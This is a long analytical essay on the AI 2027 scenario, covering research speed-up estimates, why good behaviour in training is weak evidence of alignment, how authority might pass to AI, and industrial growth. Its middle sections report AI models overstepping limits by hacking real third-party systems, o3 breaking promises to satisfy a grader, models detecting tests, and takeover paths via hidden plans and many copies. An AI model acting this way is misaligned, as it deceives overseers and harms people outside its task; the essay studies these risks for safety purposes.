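*AI 2027* includes a bottleneck, and the critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* concerns how much AI can speed up research despite it. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, states that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If a research project spends a tenth of its time on experiments that nobody can hurry, the project can go at most 10 times faster, even if everything else takes no time. A multiplier of 50 is possible only if such experiments take up no more than 2 percent of the original time.

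The scenario's timetable depends heavily on these multipliers. According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the underlying forecast implies that, without AI help or more computing power, people would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. The forecast assumes a multiplier of 5 for an AI that codes better than any human, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent one and 2,000 for general superintelligence. If the multipliers were much smaller, progress that the forecast expects to take months would take years.

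However, AI researchers might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, which would reduce the share of time that experiments take and raise the limit. Nobody can calculate in advance how much smaller the experiments could get.

### What eight times as much code does for research

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this figure to estimate the change in research speed.

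Kwa's main calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use when production requires more than one input. Here the inputs are code (*C*) and everything else a researcher does (*N*), such as choosing ideas and interpreting results:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

*Y* is research output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If code output rises *M* times and the rest stays the same, each researcher's total output rises by

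*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. A researcher who used to spend half of each day coding would now do nearly three days' work in one day.

Research as a whole speeds up less than researchers' productivity rises, because it also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and computing power at 0.45. Under this formula, making researchers 2.8 times more productive speeds up research and development about 1.8 times. Doubling the overall speed would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

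The result hardly changes if coding and other work are somewhat harder or easier to substitute for each other than the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes. Kwa can also rule out the extreme case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as long as the new code is as valuable as the old. In that case, researchers with β = 0.5 would have no use for more than twice as much code, so they would not have increased their output eightfold.

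The estimate may be too high because AI often uses more lines of code for the same function. Correcting for this could reduce it to about 2. Researchers may also have AI write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, or spend more time on coding because it has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. But the estimate covers only help with code, so it would be too low if AI also helped researchers choose experiments.

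### Reality compared with the story

*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, so people can check whether it moves too fast. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was 58 to 66 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 65 percent, a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

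OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the best AI scored 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. The progress multiplier was also lower than predicted, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the story.

These grades depend partly on how the AI Futures Project calculates them. AI's ability to do long coding tasks grew at 66 percent of the pace in the original graph, which contained an error, and at 104 percent of the pace in a corrected version. Weighting every prediction equally would give an average of 75 percent. Because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, the project preferred to average by category, which gives a lower grade.

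FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the scenario's timelines forecast, had expected slower progress from the start. Its median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, whereas the scenario has one in March 2027. FutureSearch cited research bottlenecks, commercial incentives that would distract laboratories from automating research, and government intervention.

A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the date earlier, but only to 2031. It still considers a superhuman coder in March 2027 unlikely. The obstacles seem as real as before, but FutureSearch is less sure they will slow development much. It was struck by how many events resembled the scenario, such as the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and Anthropic's decision to withhold a model with advanced hacking abilities. However, these events are better evidence about politics and security than about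 the speed of research.

In August 2026, the scenario's authors estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. They calculated that at 75 percent, AI could take over coding completely in mid-2027. Their forecasts had already stopped moving later and begun moving earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

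In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather have AI systems and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, had given such an AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

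The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. FutureSearch counts government intervention as a reason for delay, so its dates aren't directly comparable. A reader who expects strict regulation could believe that the technology would be ready in 2027 if companies went at full speed, and still expect it to arrive much later.

### Evidence from the laboratories in late 2026

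The new forecast relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the story.

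Many researchers had expected a much smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, in effect reverses Kwa's calculation and argues that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that researchers now work about 10 times faster.

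Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about 12, but this is weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. In one METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by about 20 percent.

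The doubling is also uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

A pseudonymous writer offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks similar and might be a delayed effect of the same training method. If so, it was a single jump rather than the start of a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that reasoning models seem to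 explain the faster progress on three of the four measures it studied. METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, so the remaining dispute is about what has kept progress fast since then.

OpenAI published data on its *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

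This doesn't mean research became seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with a large amount of computing power it hadn't yet used for pretraining. That would produce a sudden improvement even if AI had done none of the research.

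Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Broader measures of capability show no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss data are therefore poor evidence that AI is already speeding up research.

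The findings from Anthropic are better evidence of this, but they don't settle whether *r* is greater than 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but considers a self-sustaining acceleration only moderately more likely than before. Computing power hadn't started growing faster, so if extra labour from AI doubled the pace of research, experiments can't be as severe a bottleneck as some economists believed. Experiments could still become a severe bottleneck as research speeds up further, and Davidson thinks it "could go either way".

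### What a slower takeoff would change

In *AI 2027*, the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months. At 65 percent of that speed, it would take about 14 months, which would hardly change the scenario. At a fifth of the speed, which the authors also considered plausible, it would take almost four years.

OpenBrain's committee votes on Agent-4 while the evidence is inconclusive and China is two months behind. Four years would give researchers time to repeat their tests and develop better ones, and Congress time to pass laws. A two-month lead would also matter less, because it would amount to 10 months of ordinary research at a multiplier of 5, compared with more than eight years at a multiplier of 50. Rivals would have more chances to catch up, and a system like Clymer's U3 would have to hide its plans for much longer.

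The main danger might also depend on the speed. 80,000 Hours associates an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months with a sudden loss of control or a small group seizing power. If AI, technology and industry instead accelerate over 5 to 20 years, it considers gradual disempowerment the greater concern. In that slower scenario, chips and robots would drive most of the growth, and better algorithms would contribute a small part.

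But slower research wouldn't make AI systems better aligned, since the flaw in Agent-4's training could arise at any pace of research. Companies and governments would still have reasons to give AI more authority over industry if it did the work better and more cheaply. Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable, for example, takes over much of the world's labour before it becomes superintelligent. Once AI systems controlled factories that could build more factories, the growth of the robot economy would depend mostly on physical limits, however long the research had taken.

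Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if progress doesn't accelerate after that. He thinks even that pace would be too fast for people to handle.

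## How a misaligned AI could be trusted with industry and weapons

Faster research would give a company a very capable AI system, but it would still have no factories, power stations or weapons. In *AI 2027*, the system gets them because officials trust it. For that to happen, a hostile AI has to pass as trustworthy for a year or more, and companies and governments have to choose to give it authority.

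### Why good behaviour in training is weak evidence

Companies train their leading models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the result, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. The grader may be a person, another AI or an automatic test. The score measures what the model did, but usually not why.

A grader can check only some of the statements a model makes. Suppose a model designs a pump and reports that the design passed its tests and has no other faults it knows of. The grader can rerun the tests, so a model that lies about the results loses points. But the grader can't check whether the model knows of other faults, so a model that keeps quiet about one may score higher than a model that mentions it. Training could therefore produce either an honest model or one that is honest only about things people can verify.

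In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers worry about misalignment as early as Agent-1. It flatters them, and in a few staged tests it tries to get better ratings by hiding evidence of its failures. The researchers can write down the rules they want it to follow, but they can judge whether it has adopted those rules only from its behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might want approval for its own sake or, like Agent-4, so that its developers leave it unchanged and give it more influence later. In both cases it would behave like an honest model whenever the grader rewarded honesty. More varied training doesn't necessarily help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full marks, which leaves nothing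 for training to correct.

The difference between a misaligned AI and an aligned one would appear when nobody was grading their work, or when the grader couldn't tell good work from bad. Much industrial planning is hard to grade. It may take ten years to find out whether a power station was in the right place, and the officials who approved it may have relied on the AI's own forecasts.

### Barak's objection: bounded misalignment

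A hostile AI could pass its tests, but training might not produce one. Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that today's models don't have the kind of misalignment these scenarios require. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who speaks here only for himself, accepts that models lie, disobey instructions and cheat on tests. But he observes that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model may follow the letter of the request and miss its point, or it may ignore limits any user would have wanted so that it can finish the task. It doesn't pretend to do the work while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak calls these task-related failures *bounded misalignment*.

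For example, a model with bounded misalignment that was told to cut a factory's electricity bill might switch off the ventilation or report savings it hadn't made, but it wouldn't divert the electricity to a project of its own.

If Barak is right, people can use AI systems to check each other. A model that runs the factory and a model that looks for fraud have different instructions and no common purpose, so they won't hide each other's violations. Suppose each monitor misses a fifth of all violations, independently of the others. Three monitors would then miss fewer than 1 percent. If the monitors shared a hidden aim with the system they were watching, adding more wouldn't help. People could also use a monitor that is more capable than the system it watches, whereas OpenBrain has to rely on older models that can't follow what Agent-5 is doing.

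Barak doubts that today's models have hidden plans, partly because they already plan very well. If that ability were enough to produce scheming, he argues, some signs of scheming should have appeared by now. As an example of the ability, he cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary. Some people answer that the models scheme too well for anyone to notice. Barak recommends monitoring models throughout training, so that developers have a chance to catch scheming before a model gets good at it.

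Barak doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or try to prove that it is the main kind, and he can't guarantee that misalignment will stay bounded as models improve. He thinks even bounded misalignment could do great harm, especially when AI helps to build its successors. If each generation had 90 percent of its predecessor's misalignment, about a third would remain after ten generations, while at 110 percent it would grow to about 2.6 times its original level. Barak thinks misalignment is very unlikely to stay exactly constant, so it will either grow or shrink, and he is optimistic that companies can make it shrink.

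### Evidence from models in 2026

Several incidents fit Barak's description. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The testers had given it internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models got into third parties' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

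In all these cases, the models had a hacking task and pursued it against the wrong targets. That looks more like excessive zeal than a secret plan, but the motive made little difference to the people affected. A model that oversteps its limits in an exercise might also do so while running a port.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety laboratory Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tested more directly what a model is trying to achieve. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style, *f*, and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of programs written in style *f*, the model's preference for the grader is

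gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, users don't) − *R*(users want *f*, grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader when the grader and users disagree, while a negative gap means that it follows the users. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented EU law. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, and it usually identified which one a model had been trained to please.

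They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. A late version of o3 broke its promise in 87 percent of runs if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and in 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

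These results partly support Barak. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its coding task is still working on the task. Reward-seeking wouldn't necessarily make models cover for each other, because a monitor scored on catching violations has no reason to let one pass. But the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted, so good behaviour in a test would be poor evidence of how it would behave outside one. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to power. And the models tested were unfinished versions of a 2025 model, without the training meant to make such models safe.

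Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more reassuring about its newer models. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They ran no experiments and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but made no redactions.

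Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, this reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and an AI able to run a country's industry would be far more capable than the ones they reviewed.

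Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. An honest model might notice the same clues, so this isn't a sign of hostility. But testers can no longer assume that the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report.

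None of these findings is a clear case of a model pursuing a long-term plan of its own, so Barak's description fits today's models better. It is much less certain that current tests would reveal such a plan in a model that could hide it.

### Why people would hand over authority

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains why he expects people to cooperate. He thinks the first superintelligences will ask for money, government support and factories whether or not they are aligned. An aligned system would also want to automate the economy quickly, to cure diseases and make people richer, so people could not identify a hostile system by this request alone.

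Alexander expects them to get all three. Investors would be eager to own part of a superintelligence, and AI companies could already afford a lot of industry. In 2025 OpenAI's valuation exceeded the combined market value of all American carmakers except Tesla.

An AI could also gain authority without anyone formally granting it. Suppose a company that runs an electricity grid uses an AI to recommend which power stations to run. Engineers check every recommendation at first. After a year in which most of their corrections turn out to be mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company moves the engineers to other work. Officials can still legally reject the AI's advice, but soon nobody can offer them an alternative.

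In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an influential case against expecting a sudden transformation, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person who has to approve every decision an AI makes usually ends up approving them without scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access.

AI already does some of the work of checking AI models. When Anthropic looked for further hacking incidents, it searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Without Claude, Anthropic would have needed an enormous staff to read them or left most of them unread. Its risk report also includes a section by Claude reviewing the risk assessment.

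A government that expected a rival country to automate fully would find it very hard to hold back. Alexander imagines that full automation could produce economic growth of 50 percent a year, and half-hearted automation 25 percent. At those rates, after five years the fully automated economy would be about 7.6 times its original size, and the half-heartedly automated one about 3 times.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the consequences. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and failed. For races between countries, they compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race because a reactor accident mainly harms the country that built the reactor.

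These remedies work best when people can trace a harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where attributing harm is much harder than after a car crash. Investigators would probably find out if an AI caused a factory explosion, but the damage would be much harder to recognise if the AI slanted a ministry's investment plans for several years.

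Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their argument, because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Armies have strong reasons to accept risks that a car company would avoid, since falling behind an enemy may be worse than an accident, and secrecy keeps out most independent inspectors. Barak expects considerable pressure to give classified users models that refuse less often, because soldiers need systems that follow clear and predictable rules. If such a model obeyed only because it was being graded, the army would have given control of weapons to a system it had no reason to trust.

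Even so, armies may not adopt AI quickly. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon begins to expand its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the work.

Regulation would delay industrial projects too, so governments in *AI 2027* waive it inside special economic zones. Alexander considers this a natural solution if superintelligence arrives while the rest of the economy is unchanged. A government could offer land that nobody else wants, such as desert, and perhaps a few city blocks around the car factories in Detroit. But permits and safety inspections also give outsiders a chance to examine a project and stop it. A zone without them would lose many of the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Opponents would still have a chance to block the zone itself, because creating it would take a public decision.

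The people who built the first factories in the zones on the AI's instructions would have little reason to object. Each would get a reasonable task, such as fitting a motor, and few would know what the whole plant was for.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in automated workplaces, but they predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. They quote the researcher Karen Levy on truck drivers, who besides driving inspect and repair their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers, all of which is difficult to automate. As long as an AI needed people for such work, those people could refuse to do it.

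Agent-5 only has to be as persuasive as a lobbyist, though Alexander sees no reason why an AI couldn't be more charismatic than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in some experiments on AI persuasion, participants stood to lose nothing, or at most a £20 bonus. But their prediction doesn't cover an investor who buys shares in a robot factory or a general who accepts a better weapon, because neither would be acting against their own interests.

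### Whether AI systems would need permission

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems might be able to take over without persuading anyone in power, even if they were only about as capable as humans. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running a copy, and he estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If the copies all aimed to take over, people would face an opponent with the workforce of a very large country. The copies could earn money, do research and recruit human allies until they had enough resources to win.

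The argument depends heavily on the number of copies. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 do as much thinking as 15 million people, a small fraction of Karnofsky's figure. The copies would also start out on computers whose owners could switch them off. To build an independent base, they would have to work in secret, as Sable and U3 do, or use access they already had. They would also all have to share the same goal, which is unlikely if their misalignment is bounded in Barak's sense.

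However, companies could give AI systems access as they deploy more of them. A company that used a million AI agents would give each of them an account, some data and perhaps a small budget. No executive would have to decide to hand over control of the company. If the agents turned out to share an aim, a population like the one Karnofsky describes would already have legitimate access to the company's systems.

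### How quickly institutions give way

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, contrasts their account with *AI 2027*, where AI develops in an isolated laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research and ordinary use to shape each other over a long period as AI develops. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws gradually adapt.

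Each of these steps takes time. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and workforce. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't let them learn by making many mistakes on public roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing, but want to prevent capable systems from gaining power. They think organisations will do much of this anyway by trusting AI with small tasks before large ones. If a robot ignored traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. This would catch a clumsy AI, but one like Agent-4 would pass the early tests in order to gain more authority.

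For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on detection. They regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for lies. The reviews by METR and AISI suggest that this engineering still needs much more work.

Rapid progress since 2025 doesn't refute the essay's thesis. Interest in the essay grew after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called this reaction strange because the thesis had never depended on the quality of a single model.

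In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still claim that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to improve quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. They and Bommasani now write that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and they call society's resilience to shocks the most neglected defence. They also want to remove some obstacles that slow AI down, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

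Adoption figures from late 2026 support the idea that AI is spreading gradually. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of US employees reported using AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect from AI on their operating profit, a share that hadn't grown.

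A takeover wouldn't require most businesses to use AI. In *AI 2027*, AI gains authority through one AI company, a few government offices and the armed forces, and then over factories designed for AI from the start. Adoption is also very uneven, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms already use AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would still hinder a takeover, because the new factories would need ore, parts and transport from other companies.

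### Resistance and reliance in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

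In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee faces a similar choice and votes to continue. OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release despite strong competition, but it was an easier decision than the fictional one. GPT-6.1 Astra had visibly failed its tests, whereas the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. OpenAI also soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

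AISI showed similar restraint after the incident with Mythos 5. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, after tightening internet access and introducing real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Public resistance has concentrated on data centres. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

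These votes could slow the supply of computing power, but they were about living next to a data centre and don't limit what AI may control. Companies can build elsewhere, and a national government determined to create special economic zones might override local objections.

Barak describes how such resistance could backfire. If too few data centres were built, companies might reserve scarce computing power for their most lucrative customers. After a serious incident, a frightened government might restrict new models to AI research and national security. The most capable systems would then do the riskiest work, with few outsiders able to notice when something went wrong.

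In November 2026 AI leaders began to argue publicly about how much authority AI should have. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

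Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

This dispute is weak evidence that a handover has begun, because nobody gave an AI any new powers in it. Amodei's distinction is easier to apply to a car than to an electricity grid. Running the grid is a task, and so is planning the mines that supply it or the factories that use its power. A single system that did all of these would make many of the decisions that governments and boards of directors make now.

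## How fast factories and robots could multiply

An AI that ran a country's factories would still depend on the people who work in them. To do without them, it would need machines that can do physical work and build more machines like themselves. Physical output could then compound rapidly, which researchers call an *industrial explosion*.

### Why labour limits growth

If a country doubled its number of factories but not its workforce, half of the factories would have no staff, so nobody would pay to build the extra ones. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this is why people invest so little of what they produce. They consume about four-fifths of it, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines.

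If robots could do all the work, a country could manufacture workers as well as factories. It could then reinvest much more of its output, and each round of investment would supply both the machines and the labour for the next. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed the economic models and found that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even without automated research. Automating research alone might not have that effect, so a laboratory with superhuman AI researchers wouldn't necessarily transform the economy.

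Most economists expect much less from AI. In a well-known estimate, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu predicts that AI will add about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Economists who predict slow growth may be right, but he thinks they are really making a prediction about technology, which is that full automation won't happen.

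Full automation requires AI that can do both office work and physical work, and Binder expects AGI to manage both. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Since the late 1940s, people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators. In Binder's view, this shows that machines can already do skilled physical work when something competent controls them.

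### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Output could start to rise before robots replace anyone. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages, beginning with human labour directed by AI. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them at each step. The AI could also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects.

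Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, and better management might triple what firms produce. Output might double again if office workers displaced by AI took up manual work. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10. But to produce that much, the workers would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, and those supplies take time to expand.

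In the next stage, autonomous factories would replace human physical labour. Mines, factories and vehicles would form a network that could produce more of everything in it, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

The estimate comes from two rough calculations. In the first, American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about twice what they produce in a year, so factories might take two years to produce their own value. Better management by AI could shorten that. The second assumes a $100,000 robot that does the work of six average employees by working day and night and more efficiently. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year, enough to pay for another robot in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise costs and lengthen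 this to one to two years, but savings on human engineers and managers would bring it back to about a year. The one-year figure is only a rough guide, since the note's appendix also gives a looser estimate of "a few years".

The doubling time would shrink if robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before growth becomes twice as fast. Suppose it takes three doublings, each lasting a year. The next three would take six months each, so there would be 64 times as many robots after four and a half years. Without any improvement, there would be about 23 times as many.

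The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger objects. Small things can generally copy themselves faster than big ones. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, fruit flies in days and some bacteria in hours. Forethought therefore considers days or weeks a reasonable limit for how fast machines could eventually double. *AI 2027* makes the same comparison and gives the hypothetical example of something like algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

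Fast-breeding organisms such as rats prove that rapid copying is physically possible, but they don't make industrial equipment such as turbines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series, Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power a real economy. Forethought requires that self-copying machines be able to eventually rebuild all of modern industry, and nobody yet knows how to make machines as small as algae do so.

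### How fast existing industry could reproduce itself

Binder's main calculation relies on input-output tables rather than on unknown technology. These tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as the ore and electricity used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

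Binder combines 2017 US tables covering 402 industries with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He replaces human workers with robots and computers but leaves production methods unchanged. He then uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

A simplified version with one industry shows how the calculation works. Let *a* be the inputs used up per unit of output, including worn-out machines, and let *k* be the capital needed per unit of yearly output. If everything left over becomes new capital, output grows at the rate

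*g* = (1 − *a*) / *k*

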